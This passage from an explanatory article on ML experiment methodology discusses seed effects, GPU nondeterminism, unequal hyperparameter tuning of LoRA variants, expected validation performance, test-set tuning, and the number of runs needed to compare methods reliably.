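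These errors are tiny at first. *DASH* (2026) reports that when the same gradients were computed ten times, the largest deviation averaged 0.0002 or 0.0005 with ordinary attention kernels, depending on which tokens could attend to which, and was zero with deterministic kernels. But a small difference can grow over hundreds of updates. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) cites a finding by Summers and Dinneen that changing a single bit of the initial weights leads to a very different final model.

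*AQLoRA* (2026) measured how much scores varied with and without a fixed seed when fine-tuning phi-1.5, a small language model, using LoRA with the frozen weights stored at reduced precision. Six runs with different seeds had a standard deviation of 0.25 points. Three runs with the same seed had a standard deviation of 0.24, where perfect repeatability would have given zero. Three runs can't show that the seed has no effect, because the 95% interval for the second figure goes from about 0.12 to 1.5, assuming normally distributed scores. Comparisons of variance between methods were also unreliable with so few runs. With three seeds per method, the variance of one method's scores was 71 times that of the other's, but with six seeds the ratio was 1.2.

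### Making a run repeatable

PyTorch has a deterministic mode that replaces many of the order-dependent kernels. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026), a study of classifiers for unsafe prompts, neither LoRA nor full fine-tuning was exactly repeatable with a fixed seed. The deterministic mode made both repeatable and added no overhead at that scale. It also changed the course of training from the first few updates, so switching it on afterwards would not have recovered the original models. The main experiment used the ordinary kernels, so, according to the paper, a rerun will reproduce its distributions of scores but not the exact numbers.

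Deterministic mode does not always work. *Recency Is the Wrong Axis* (2026) describes a model whose reruns matched exactly at only 30% of positions, whether or not the mode was on. The cause was one vendor-supplied attention routine, and disabling it raised the match to 100%. This test involved running a trained model, and exact repetition is generally harder in training. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* reports identical outputs without any deterministic settings, as long as the GPU type, software versions, number format, kernels and division of the model among GPUs all stayed the same.

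The slowdown from deterministic inference varies widely. *Reproducible LoRA Inference Through Deterministic Split-K Reduction* (2026) replaces one order-dependent LoRA kernel with a fixed-order version that is 1.7% slower. Making its output independent of the batch slows a server more. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) cites throughput losses of about 61% for an early implementation and about 34% for a later one.

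Many conclusions do not need exact repetition. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) compares the outputs of one fine-tuned model on two types of GPU. The text differed in about 58% of the calls, but all nine conclusions that the researchers rechecked stayed the same. Accuracy changed by at most one percentage point in any configuration. A change of that size is unlikely to affect a conclusion about a large effect, but it could be larger than the 0.8-point gap between methods A and B in the earlier example.

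### Repetition and the next seed

If training is perfectly repeatable, a hundred runs of method B with seed 42 all give the same result, so they count as only one observation of how the method behaves across seeds. Seed 43 could give 83% or 86%.

The *HALDETECT* entry nearly published a chance result from a single seed as a trend. With seed 42, the error score fell from 0.049 to 0.035 as the training set grew from 2,000 to 3,000 items, which looked like a steady benefit from more data. The improvement came from 14 of the 1,000 test items. Three new seeds gave curves that crossed one another, and their average stayed between 0.0397 and 0.0407. If the software had been fully deterministic, rerunning the original code would have reproduced the apparent trend exactly.

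A popular seed can also give worse results than others. *Three-Phase Transformer* (2026) trained a small language model from scratch and took its headline result from seed 42, which later turned out to be the worst of five seeds.

Leaving the seed unfixed doesn't help if each setting is still run only once. In *The learner who does not learn*, Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz (2026) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model to score well on a measure of good tutoring. They trained once at each of four LoRA ranks without fixing the seed, and they acknowledge that they can't tell differences between the ranks from differences in initialization. Their main finding is that at every rank, and in every case they tested, the model gave lesson plans that repeated the same teaching choices in all five activities. Random variation between runs is a poor explanation for this finding, because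 the result was so extreme in all four runs.

### Why a shared seed does not make a matched pair

Two methods given the same seed may use the random numbers for different things, so sharing a seed doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. Suppose both methods get seed 42, but method A updates all the weights and method B uses LoRA. Only method B needs random values for a matrix in every adapted layer. If the program then shuffles the data with the same generator, the two methods train on the examples in different orders.

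Dropout has the same problem. Bertrand and colleagues describe how PyTorch's GPU generator keeps a counter that advances with each request for random numbers. If method B has one more dropout layer than method A, its counter is soon higher than A's, and the two methods switch off different activations from then on. Even identical draws can have different effects, because they act on different weights. *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (2024) warns for this reason that using the same seeds does not rule out chance as the explanation for a gap between methods.

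Researchers can create genuine pairs by giving the data order, the initial weights and the dropout their own generators. Both methods can then share a data order even if their initial weights have nothing in common. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) recommends pairing of this kind, with new seeds for each pair, and notes that it may not make sense for every source of variation. The benefit depends on $\rho$, the correlation between the two methods' scores over pairs. If the scores have standard deviations $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$, the variance of the difference is

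$$\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2-2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B$$

If both standard deviations are 2 points and the correlation $\rho$ is 0.5, the difference has a standard deviation of 2 points. With no correlation, it is 2.8 points, the same as for unpaired runs. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) also reports that pairing helped in an economic simulation when outcomes were positively correlated.

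Fine-tuning runs that share a seed may not have much correlation to exploit. On RTE, Dodge and colleagues found that most of the variance came from the combination of initialization and data order, so an order that suits one method may not suit another. Checking this takes several pairs of runs, because $\rho$ can't be estimated from one.

### Seeds that reach only part of the run

A researcher can report results from several seeds and still leave an important source of randomness fixed by mistake. In *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough*, Liu and Wu (2026) adapted LLaVA-1.5, which takes both images and text, so that image tokens skip most of its later layers. They trained the main versions of their 7-billion-parameter model with three seeds each and reported means and standard deviations.

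Liu and Wu's program passed the seed to the function that controls initial weights and dropout, but not to the part of the training library that shuffles the data. All three runs of each version therefore went through the 665,000 training examples in the same order, and the standard deviations leave out any effect of data order. They disclose the error and give a one-line fix, which is to call the library's general seeding function immediately before training starts. They had not yet rerun the experiments with it.

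They describe the reported deviation as a lower bound on the full seed variance. This holds on average. If $S$ is the score and $o$ the data order, the total variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(S)=\mathbb{E}_o\big[\mathrm{Var}(S\mid o)\big]+\mathrm{Var}_o\big(\mathbb{E}[S\mid o]\big)$$

The first term is the spread within one data order, averaged over all orders, and it can't exceed the total. Liu and Wu measured the spread within a single order, which might be unusually stable or unstable, so their figure could be above or below the total. GPU arithmetic may also have contributed to the spread they measured.

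Fixing the data order may leave out only a modest amount of variation, since it barely reduced the spread in Dodge and colleagues' BERT runs. The more serious limitation is that each of Liu and Wu's averages covers only one data order, and a different order could have shifted all three runs together. On ScienceQA, a set of science questions, one of their designs scored 64.7% and another 63.5%, with standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.2 points. The gap is large compared with those standard deviations, but they don't include variation from changing the data order.

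*Three-Phase Transformer* deliberately made the same choice, varying the initial weights over five seeds while keeping the data seed at 42. This is a sound way to isolate the effect of initialization. However, the paper then treats the resulting standard deviation as the noise level for any single-seed claim at that scale, even though that noise level should also include variation from data order.

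The opposite error is to reuse seeds by accident. *Routing Probes Can Improve Without New Information* (2026) reports an audit of every seed in its permutation tests. The program had calculated seeds from index numbers, and 6,400 pairs matched across analyses that were supposed to be separate. The permutations still differed because the data did, but the random errors of the analyses were no longer fully independent.

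### Bethard's audit of published papers

Bethard (2022), in *We need to talk about random seeds*, classified the ways researchers in natural language processing use seeds into three he considers safe and two he considers risky. He counted these uses in 85 articles from the ACL Anthology, the field's main archive.

| Use of the seed | Bethard's verdict | Articles |
|---|---|---|
| Train with several seeds and keep the model with the best validation score | Safe | 12 |
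| Train with several seeds and let the models vote | Safe | 13 |
| Measure how sensitive a method is to the seed | Safe | 12 |
| Use one fixed seed | Risky | 24 |
| Compare methods by their score distributions over seeds alone | Risky | 24 |

By this count, 48 of the 85 articles (56%) contained a risky use. Bethard objects that a single fixed seed doesn't guarantee the same result on a rerun, and cites the history of TensorFlow, another training library. He also objects that it tends to understate what the method could achieve with a better seed.

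To find the articles, Bethard searched the archive on 29 June 2021 for the phrases "random seed" and "neural network". The search returned at most 100 results, and he took all of them. He removed items that weren't articles and articles that used seeds only for other purposes, such as choosing data. The remaining 85 dated from 2015 to 2021. He read them himself and put each in one category, choosing arbitrarily in the few cases where more than one applied.

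The figures therefore describe only the top results of one search, and the 56% is not an estimate for the whole field. The search could not find articles that never mention a seed. Bethard argues that most of these probably used one fixed seed, which would make his count of 24 too low as a share of the total. This is plausible, but the search would also have missed articles that averaged over "five runs" without using the phrase "random seed". No second reader checked the categories. Bethard calls the analysis illustrative, and he saw no clear decline in risky uses over the years.

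No newer audit of this kind seems to exist, and Zhou and colleagues still relied on Bethard's counts in 2025 as evidence of how researchers use seeds. Bethard's audit predates most LoRA fine-tuning of large generative models, so current practice could be better or worse.

### Is the seed a hyperparameter or noise?

The 24 articles in the last row of the table make up half of Bethard's risky total, but that classification is disputed, because they did what other researchers had recommended. Reimers and Gurevych in 2017 compared implementations by rerunning them with different seeds, and Crane in 2018 urged researchers to "report the distribution of results from a range of seeds". On their view, the seed is noise to average over, and only the other 24 articles in Bethard's total, which used a single seed, were risky (28% of the sample).

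Bethard treats the seed as a hyperparameter like the learning rate, so he thinks researchers should search for a good one. He objects to comparing methods by varying only the seed. He argues that most of the runs are irrelevant if the aim is to find the best model each method can produce, because they use poor seeds. If the aim is to compare the methods in general, the runs cover only a narrow range of what each can do, because every other hyperparameter stays the same.

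The two sides are largely answering different questions. Let $S(\lambda,r)$ be the score with hyperparameters $\lambda$ and seed $r$. Someone who wants the best obtainable model, for a competition or a product, is looking for

$$\max_{\lambda,r}S(\lambda,r)$$

Someone deciding whether to use a method on their own data will draw a new seed and wants to know the expected result:

$$\mathbb{E}_r\big[S(\lambda,r)\big]$$

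These can favour different methods. Suppose methods C and D both have normally distributed scores, with C averaging 80% with a standard deviation of 1 point and D averaging 79% with a standard deviation of 3 points.

| | Method C | Method D |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score of one new run | 80.0% | 79.0% |
| Expected score of the best of 20 runs | 81.9% | 84.6% |

A researcher who can do only one run should choose C. One who can do 20 should choose D, if the differences between its runs are real and not luck on the validation questions. Jordan's results suggest that these differences are largely real for BERT-large on MRPC but mostly luck for BERT-base.

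Treating the seed as a hyperparameter is also difficult because seeds don't behave like learning rates. A good learning rate often works reasonably well on a similar task, and slightly different values give similar results, but neither is obviously true of seeds. Bethard accepts that there is no intuitive reason for one seed to be better than another, and Zhou and colleagues found none that did well on every task. If GPU arithmetic makes runs with the same seed differ about as much as runs with different seeds, as *AQLoRA* suggests, publishing the winning seed may not let others recover the winning model, so the researcher needs to publish the weights of the selected checkpoint.

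Bethard recommends comparing the best models by bootstrapping, which means scoring them repeatedly on random resamples of the test questions. This measures test-sampling error and can show that one checkpoint is better than another, but not that the method that produced it would do better again with new seeds. Most papers that propose a method make that kind of claim about the method.

Averaging over seeds is the better approach for such a claim, and Kirouane and Petrocheilos took it in 2026. They treat runs that differ only in their seed as the control condition, because these show how much scores vary when the recipe stays the same. But Bethard's point about the narrow slice still applies here. In the earlier equation for the gap between methods A and B, averaging over more seeds shrinks the luck term $\varepsilon_B-\varepsilon_A$ but does not change $d_A-d_B$, the effect of unequal settings,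 such as a badly chosen learning rate for one method.

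## Untuned hyperparameters and unequal tuning

Hyperparameters can distort a comparison when the methods share a setting that suits one of them better, or when one method gets more tuning than the other.

### How a shared setting can favour one method

Many papers give every method the same hyperparameters, which would be fair if all the methods worked best at the same settings. Let $f_A(\eta)$ be method A's score at learning rate $\eta$, averaged over seeds, with everything else held constant. The score is low at small rates, where the model learns little in the updates available, and at large rates, where training breaks down. It peaks in between, at a rate $\eta_A^*$ that depends on the method.

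A comparison at one shared rate $\eta_0$ measures $f_B(\eta_0)-f_A(\eta_0)$. If the two curves peak at different rates, this may compare a point near the top of one curve with a point far down the side of the other. Near its peak a smooth curve is close to a parabola, so on a logarithmic scale the points that method A loses are roughly

$$d_A \approx c_A\,(\log\eta_0-\log\eta_A^*)^2$$

where $c_A$ is larger for a more sharply peaked curve. If two curves are equally sharp, the method whose best rate is twice as far from the default loses four times as many points. A default inherited from older work will tend to favour the older method. A rate that researchers settled on while developing a new method will tend to favour the new one.

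In *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2018) gave an early warning about unequal tuning of the LSTM, a type of network common in language modelling before the transformer. Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) recount in *Learning Rate Matters* that two published improvements on the LSTM owed their gains to more careful tuning, not to their more complex designs. When every design had a fair hyperparameter search, the standard LSTM performed best.

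### An audit of 64 LoRA papers

Researchers have proposed dozens of variants of LoRA, usually with evidence that the variant beats the original. Lee and colleagues checked how 64 papers on these variants had tuned their methods. The sample included 54 papers from major conferences and journals of the past three years and ten preprints that were either widely cited or recent. Of the 64 papers, 46 reported results from a fixed learning rate, and only one tuned the learning rate, batch size and rank together. Many of those that did tune published only the best score, so readers can't tell whether the search range included each method's best setting.

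A fixed learning rate doesn't make a paper's conclusion wrong. To find out how much it matters, Lee and colleagues ran their own search on LoRA and nine variants, four of which appear in most of the experiments:

- PiSSA fills $A$ and $B$ from the largest singular components of the pretrained weight matrix, the directions in which it stretches its input most.
- MiLoRA uses the smallest components instead.
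- Init[AB] gives both matrices random starting values.
- DoRA learns the size and the direction of the weight change separately.

With the first three, the product $BA$ is not zero at the start, so the program subtracts the initial product from the frozen weights to make training begin exactly at the pretrained model.

The search covered four models with 0.6 to 13 billion parameters, and tasks in mathematics, code, commonsense reasoning and instruction following. For every combination of model and task, Lee and colleagues tried up to 16 learning rates, spaced by factors of about 1.8, over a range that included the peak. For some combinations they also varied the batch size from 16 to 512 and the rank from 4 to 256. They tested all ten methods on the two smaller models, but only LoRA and the four variants above on the larger ones. They kept the schedules, warm-up and choice of layers to adapt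 the same throughout.

| Model and task | Methods | Best peak minus worst peak, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, mathematics | 10 | 0.84 |
| Gemma-3-1B, mathematics | 5 | 0.52 |
| Llama-2-7B, mathematics | 5 | 0.43 |
| Llama-2-7B, code | 5 | 1.75 |
| Llama-2-13B, mathematics | 5 | 1.81 |

The peaks are close together, and the newer methods don't consistently score higher. On Llama-2-13B no variant beat LoRA by more than 0.61 points, so most of the 1.81-point gap comes from a variant that did worse than LoRA. The results changed somewhat with rank. On Gemma's mathematics task, PiSSA was up to 1.67 points behind LoRA at ranks of 32 and below, and 0.33 ahead at rank 256. DoRA's largest lead on that task was 1.1 points, at rank 8. The widest gap across all ranks was 2.15 points, on code at rank 4, slightly above the paper's general finding of 1 to 2%.

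### One table, opposite conclusions

Gemma-3-1B's mean accuracies on mathematics, over three runs at batch size 64 and rank 128, show how a paper could have reached either conclusion about PiSSA.

| Learning rate | LoRA | PiSSA | PiSSA minus LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 9.12 | 13.67 | +4.55 |
| 0.0002 | 17.54 | 20.68 | +3.14 |
| 0.00063 | 20.46 | 19.11 | −1.35 |
| 0.0011 | 19.83 | 15.53 | −4.30 |
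| Each method at its best | 20.46 | 20.68 | +0.22 |

A researcher who fixed the rate at 0.00002 would report that PiSSA improves on LoRA by half. At 0.0011 the same researcher would report that PiSSA does clear harm. In the terms of the earlier equation, LoRA loses 11.34 points by running at 0.00002 and PiSSA loses 7.01, so the gap there is

$$4.55 = 0.22 + (11.34 - 7.01)$$

and 4.33 of the 4.55 points come from the settings.

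Running more seeds would have made the wrong conclusion look more certain. At 0.00002, the standard deviations over the three runs are 0.39 points for LoRA and 0.17 for PiSSA, so the gap of 4.55 has a standard error of only about 0.25. At the two peaks, the standard deviations are near 0.8 and the gap of 0.22 has a standard error of about 0.64, so the true gap could easily be zero.

Batch size can also reverse the ranking of methods, because the best learning rate rises with it. At a learning rate of 0.0002, LoRA leads PiSSA by 0.91 points with a batch size of 16 and trails it by 3.14 with a batch size of 64. When the learning rate is well tuned, however, batch size makes little difference between 16 and 128. PiSSA then reaches about 20.6% at each of the three batch sizes tested in that range, but it never exceeds 16.1% with the rate fixed at 0.00002. Lee and colleagues therefore advise researchers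 with little computing time to fix a small or medium batch size and use the time to tune the learning rate.

They report accuracy on the test datasets at every setting, and each of their peaks appears to be the highest of those test scores, which would make it slightly too high. They used the same procedure for every method, so most of this bias should cancel out when the methods are compared. But gaps of a few tenths of a point are too small to rank the methods.

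Methods with equal peaks can also differ in how easy they are to use. On Llama-2-7B, PiSSA still scored 27.8% on mathematics and 26.9% on code at a learning rate of 0.0011, where each of the other methods fell to near zero on at least one of the two tasks. Someone who can do only one run at a guessed setting might reasonably care more about this than about the peak.

### Why the best learning rates differ

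Lee and colleagues trace the different best rates to the curvature of the loss. Consider a loss with a single weight, $L(w)=\tfrac12\lambda w^2$, where $\lambda$ is the second derivative. The gradient is $\lambda w$, so one step of plain gradient descent changes the weight to

$$w - \eta\lambda w = (1-\eta\lambda)\,w$$

With $\eta = 1/\lambda$, the weight reaches the minimum at zero in one step. If $\eta$ is above $2/\lambda$, each update moves the weight past the minimum to a point further away than where it started, so the loss keeps growing.

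A real model has many weights, and its second derivatives form a matrix called the Hessian. The largest eigenvalue of that matrix, $\lambda_{\max}$, is the curvature in the steepest direction. A single learning rate has to suit all directions, and the steepest one breaks first, which gives the rule of thumb

$$\eta^* \propto \frac{1}{\lambda_{\max}}$$

The starting values of $A$ and $B$ affect this curvature. If an update changes $B$ by $\Delta B$, the layer's weights change by $\Delta B\,A$, so the same step in $B$ changes the weights more when $A$ is large. PiSSA initializes $A$ and $B$ from the largest components of the pretrained matrix, so it probably needs smaller steps.

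Lee and colleagues tested the idea by estimating the largest eigenvalue for each adapted matrix in Qwen3-0.6B before training. The table shows typical results for one kind of attention matrix, next to the best learning rates from the search.

| Method | Curvature relative to LoRA | Best learning rate relative to LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Init[AB] | about 2 times higher | 1.8 times lower |
| MiLoRA | about 2 times higher | 3.2 times lower |
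| PiSSA | about 10 times higher | 10 times lower |
| OLoRA and LoRA-GA | up to 100 times higher | 18.2 times lower |

The variants OLoRA and LoRA-GA also change the starting values. OLoRA takes them from another decomposition of the pretrained matrix, and LoRA-GA takes them from the gradient at the first step. The methods with higher curvature need lower learning rates, but the relation isn't exactly inverse, since a hundredfold difference in curvature goes with only about an 18-fold difference in learning rate. Some deviation is expected because the inverse rule comes from plain gradient descent on a quadratic loss, while Adam rescales the step for each weight and the curvature changes during training. Curvature at the start also can't explain anything about DoRA, which may begin with the same Hessian as LoRA.

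LoRA-GA needed a learning rate more than ten times lower than LoRA's on both combinations where Lee and colleagues tested all ten methods. A researcher who knows the right rate for LoRA on a new task can still use it to guess where to start searching for LoRA-GA's.

### The unified study and the exceptions

In January 2026, a second group, He, Ye and colleagues, reached much the same conclusion in *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants*. They put 20 published variants into one codebase and ran over 3,000 experiments on 22 tasks in text generation, language understanding and image classification. LoRA and its variants were much more sensitive to the learning rate than to other hyperparameters. With proper settings, LoRA matched or beat most of the variants.

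Each study covers some of what the other leaves out. He and colleagues cover more variants and include images. Lee and colleagues point out that the unified study used language models of a single size, with a fixed rank and length of training. Their own study varied all three. Neither study settles what happens in models much larger than 13 billion parameters.

Some variants may still be better than LoRA. Lee and colleagues name LoRA-One, which sets the starting matrices from the gradient of the full weight matrix at the first step. Its developers reported a lead of about 2% over LoRA on a Llama model after thorough sweeps of the learning rate, so the objection about untuned baselines doesn't apply in the usual way. Lee and colleagues did not include LoRA-One among the nine variants in their search, so they did not independently check that lead. A variant may also have advantages that accuracy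 on the new task doesn't measure, such as forgetting less of what the model learned in pretraining.

### Unequal tuning budgets

In the invented table from the start, the researcher tried 12 learning rates for method B and one for method A. Even if neither method were better, 12 tries would usually find a higher score than one. Interpreting the result therefore requires knowing which method had the larger tuning budget. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, note that if the method with the smaller budget wins, giving it more trials won't overturn the conclusion. If the method with the larger budget wins, the cause may be the method, the budget or both. Their example is Melis, Dyer and Blunsom's LSTM, which reached its score on a standard language-modelling test after 1,500 rounds of automated search. A new model that beats it with a smaller budget is probably better,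 but one that loses to it may only have had too little tuning.

Dodge, who also led the study of 2,100 BERT runs, and his co-authors proposed that researchers report how the best score grows with the number of trials. They call this expected validation performance. Suppose that each trial picks its hyperparameters at random from a set range, independently of the others, and let $F(v)$ be the probability that one trial scores at most $v$ on the validation data. The best of $n$ trials is at most $v$ only if every one of them is, so

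$$P(V_n^* \le v) = P(V_1 \le v)\times\cdots\times P(V_n \le v) = F(v)^n$$

Expected validation performance is the mean of this distribution:

$$\mathbb{E}[V_n^*] = \int v \, dF^n(v)$$

For $n=1$ it is the average score over the whole search range, and it rises with $n$ towards the best score the range allows. Each trial's random choices can include the seed, if the researcher treats it as a hyperparameter.

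An invented example shows how the budget can decide which method wins. A robust method scores anywhere between 82% and 84%, depending on the settings, with all values equally likely. A sensitive method scores anywhere between 74% and 86%. For scores spread evenly between $a$ and $b$, $F(v)=(v-a)/(b-a)$, and the integral comes to

$$\mathbb{E}[V_n^*] = a + (b-a)\,\frac{n}{n+1}$$

| Trials per method | Robust method | Sensitive method |
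|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.0 | 80.0 |
| 2 | 83.3 | 82.0 |
| 4 | 83.6 | 83.6 |
| 12 | 83.8 | 85.1 |
| 50 | 84.0 | 85.8 |

The robust method has the higher expected score when each method gets fewer than four trials, and the sensitive method does when each gets more than four. With 12 trials, the sensitive method has a probability of $1-(10/12)^{12}$, or 89%, of scoring above 84%, which the robust method can never do. Two groups with different computing resources could each search carefully, give both methods the same number of trials, and publish opposite conclusions that are both correct for the number of trials they ran.

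*Show Your Work* reports the same kind of reversal in real experiments. On a task of sorting film reviews into five grades, logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, had higher expected accuracy than a convolutional neural network for budgets below about 10 trials, but the network did better with larger budgets. Dodge and his co-authors also retested a published finding that freezing ELMo, a pretrained language model, works better than fine-tuning it. Their results agreed with that finding for budgets between about six hours and one day of computation, but fine-tuning did better with around ten days.

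Readers can also use the curves to estimate roughly how much tuning went into a paper that doesn't report it. On the SciTail dataset, the expected score of a simple baseline matched its published value after 2 trials, while the proposed model took 20. This suggests that the proposed model was tuned much more, although the estimate depends on the search range, which Dodge and his co-authors had to choose themselves. Readers can rarely look up the true number of trials. In a random sample of fifty papers from a 2018 conference, only 10% reported it.

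Giving both methods the same number of trials isn't always fair either. In the film-review experiment, one trial took 1.56 seconds for logistic regression and 39 seconds for the neural network, so a researcher could run 250 logistic regression trials in the time of ten network trials. The search ranges can also favor a popular method, because years of earlier work have already narrowed its range to settings that do well, while a new method may start with a wide range full of poor ones. *Show Your Work* concludes that there may be no simple way to make a comparison fair, and concentrates on full reporting.

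### A dispute over the estimate

Nobody knows $F$ exactly, so researchers estimate it from the trials they ran. Let there be $N$ of these, with scores sorted from the lowest, $v_{(1)}$, to the highest, $v_{(N)}$. The 2019 paper replaces $F$ with the share of observed scores at or below each value, which gives

$$\hat V_n = \sum_{i=1}^{N} v_{(i)}\left[\left(\frac{i}{N}\right)^n - \left(\frac{i-1}{N}\right)^n\right]$$

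This is the average maximum of $n$ draws from the observed scores, putting each score back before the next draw.

Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that the estimate is too low on average for any $n$ above 1, unless all trials score the same. Suppose there are two trials, with scores of 80 and 84, and we want the expected best of two. Drawing with replacement gives four equally likely pairs, one of which is 80 twice, so the estimate is 83. But two real trials produced a best score of 84, and on average the best of two real trials is exactly what we are trying to estimate. Tang and colleagues' alternative averages the maximum over all sets of $n$ different trials:

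$$\hat U_n = \sum_{i=n}^{N} v_{(i)}\,\frac{\binom{i-1}{n-1}}{\binom{N}{n}}$$

It gives 84 in the example and has no bias.

The bias matters for comparisons because it favours methods that are easy to tune. In the invented example with 12 trials, the 2019 formula's estimate would be too low by about 0.1 points for the robust method and 0.5 for the sensitive one. In simulations by Tang and colleagues based on real document classifiers, the average estimate from 25 trials put a simple network ahead of an LSTM at budgets of 20 to 25, although the LSTM was truly better at those budgets. They also tested 95% confidence intervals made by resampling the observed scores. At a budget of 20, even with 50 trials to resample, the intervals contained the true value only about 70% of the time, because the best possible score is usually missing from the sample and resampling can't add it.

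Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021) replied in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*, accepting the proof but disputing the advice. An unbiased estimate is right on average but can still be far off in most individual cases. In their simulations, the unbiased formula's estimates varied most from one set of trials to the next, and the original formula had the smallest mean squared error, which counts both bias and variation. They then ran 100 trials each for a convolutional network and a simpler linear model and repeatedly drew subsets of 15 to 30 trials. Using the unbiased formula on these subsets led to choosing the worse model more often than using the original did.

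That last test uses the extreme case where $n$ equals the number of trials, $N$. The only set of $N$ different trials is the full set, so the unbiased formula returns the highest observed score. The result is a warning against the usual practice of comparing the two best scores, since a smoothed estimate that also uses the lower scores was more reliable. It doesn't refute Tang and colleagues' example, in which the original formula was wrong on average. When $n$ is much smaller than $N$, the two formulas nearly agree, so a researcher who runs 50 trials and reports the curve up to about 10 can mostly ignore the dispute. Both formulas also assume random search, in which the trials are independent. Hand tuning and Bayesian optimization violate this assumption because they choose the next setting based on earlier scores.

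### Tuning on the test data

Expected validation performance describes scores on the same data that guided the search. The highest of these scores is biased upward for the same reason as the best score among the 625 BERT runs. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) stresses that test scores become biased in the same way once a researcher uses the test set to choose between models.

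Researchers fairly often tune hyperparameters on the same data they use to report results. The official GLUE test labels are secret, so many papers tune and report on the same validation examples. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured how much this inflates scores on two image benchmarks and three GLUE tasks, with eight models on each. For every model, they made 30 random splits into training, validation and test data. On each split, they trained the model with 30 random settings, including the seed, for 36,000 runs in total. They then selected one of the 30 trained models by validation score and one by test score, and compared the two on the test data.

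| Benchmark | Inflation, range over eight models, in points | Searches with no inflation | Changes in the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 0.08–0.18 | 48% | None |
| MNIST-1D (simplified digits) | 0.72–1.56 | 41% | None |
| CoLA | 0.20–0.85 | 20% | One neighbouring pair |
| MRPC | 0.99–1.58 | 13% | One neighbouring pair |
| RTE | 1.26–2.81 | 26% | None |

In nearly all the searches with no inflation, both rules chose the same trained model. Inflation was largest relative to the spread between runs on the small GLUE tasks, where the two rules agreed less often. The gain is not a real improvement. When Fregonara and colleagues tested the selected CIFAR-10 settings on a separately collected set of images, those chosen on test data were not better than the others by more than ordinary variation.

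The best model stayed the same on all five benchmarks, and the pairs that swapped places had nearly equal scores. Fregonara and colleagues conclude that tuning on the test set does little harm to a comparison if every method is tuned that way, and they encourage researchers to disclose it. They also note that the resulting inflation was smaller than the standard deviation between runs in 35 of the 40 combinations of model and benchmark. This is only limited reassurance, because averaging over more runs reduces the random variation but not the inflation.

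The rankings come from averages over 30 searches per model, while most papers run only one. They also hold only when all methods are tuned in the same way. On MRPC, DeBERTa-v3-small beat RoBERTa-base by 86.2% to 86.0% when the researchers tuned both on validation data. Tuned on test data, RoBERTa-base scored 87.1%. A paper that compared this score with that of the properly tuned DeBERTa would report RoBERTa-base as 0.9 points ahead instead of 0.2 behind. Such unequal tuning can easily happen when a paper takes its baseline scores from earlier work.

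The study may also understate how much hand tuning inflates scores. Random search ignores earlier results, but a researcher who looks at the test score, changes a setting and tries again is fitting the settings to chance features of those particular examples. Fregonara and colleagues acknowledge that such a search could inflate scores more. They also measured one search at a time, whereas many groups may reuse the same test set for years.

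## How many runs a comparison needs

Even when two methods are tuned equally, their scores depend on the seed and the test questions. The number of runs needed to compare them depends on how large those two effects are relative to the gap between the methods.

### What a single score contains

Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, treat a score as the sum of three parts. For run $r$ of method $g$,

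$$S_{g,r} = \mu_g + a_{g,r} + e_{g,r}$$

The method effect $\mu_g$ is the method's average score over all seeds at the settings used. The seed effect $a_{g,r}$ is how far this run's model lies above or below that average, and $e_{g,r}$ is the test-sampling error. If every run had its own fresh test questions, the variance of a score would be

$$\mathrm{Var}(S_{g,r}) = \sigma_g^2 + v_g$$

where $\sigma_g^2$ is the variance of the seed effect and $v_g$ is the average variance from the choice of questions. A larger test set shrinks $v_g$ but leaves $\sigma_g^2$ as it was.

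Researchers normally score all runs on the same questions, so part of the test-sampling error is the same in every run. If the questions are a little too hard for both methods, the error cancels when we subtract one score from the other. If the questions suit method B, its lead is too large in every run, and extra runs would not reveal this. Repeated runs can therefore show which method is better on that test set, but whether the result extends to other questions depends on how many questions the test set has and how they were chosen.

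Many papers compute an error bar for a single score by bootstrapping the test questions. For a model with accuracy $p$ on $m$ questions, the resampled scores have a variance of about $p(1-p)/m$, which estimates $v_g$. Every resample uses answers from the same trained model, so the seed effect shifts all the resampled scores equally and adds nothing to their variance. With more questions, the interval narrows around that checkpoint's quality, $\mu_g + a_{g,r}$, rather than around $\mu_g$.

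This can be misleading, as it was in the Greek reasoning runs. With the published margin of 3.4 points, the upper end of the lowest run's interval was 72.1%, about four points below both other runs of the same recipe. Kirouane and Petrocheilos write that they had in effect assumed zero noise when judging their interventions, because they had never checked whether the same recipe would give the same score twice.

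### The chance of ranking two methods wrongly

Suppose method B is truly better than method A by $d$ points, and both methods have normally distributed scores with the same standard deviation $s$ over seeds. Here $s$ is the spread on the shared test set, so it already includes the part of the test luck that differs from run to run. With one run each, the difference between the two scores has mean $d$ and standard deviation $s\sqrt2$. The worse method comes out ahead when this difference is negative, which has probability

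$$P(\text{wrong ranking}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{-d}{s\sqrt2}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

In the 2020 BERT experiments, $s$ was 6.9 points on RTE. For a true gap of 2 points, the formula gives a probability of $\Phi(-0.205)$, or 42%, that a single run of each method ranks them wrongly, which is only slightly better than tossing a coin. On SST, where $s$ was 0.28 points, a true gap of 0.5 points leads to the wrong ranking 10% of the time.

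Averaging over several runs lowers the probability slowly. With $n$ runs per method, it becomes $\Phi(-d\sqrt{n}/(s\sqrt2))$. On RTE, it is still 32% with five runs of each method and 26% with ten.

### The number of runs for a reliable result

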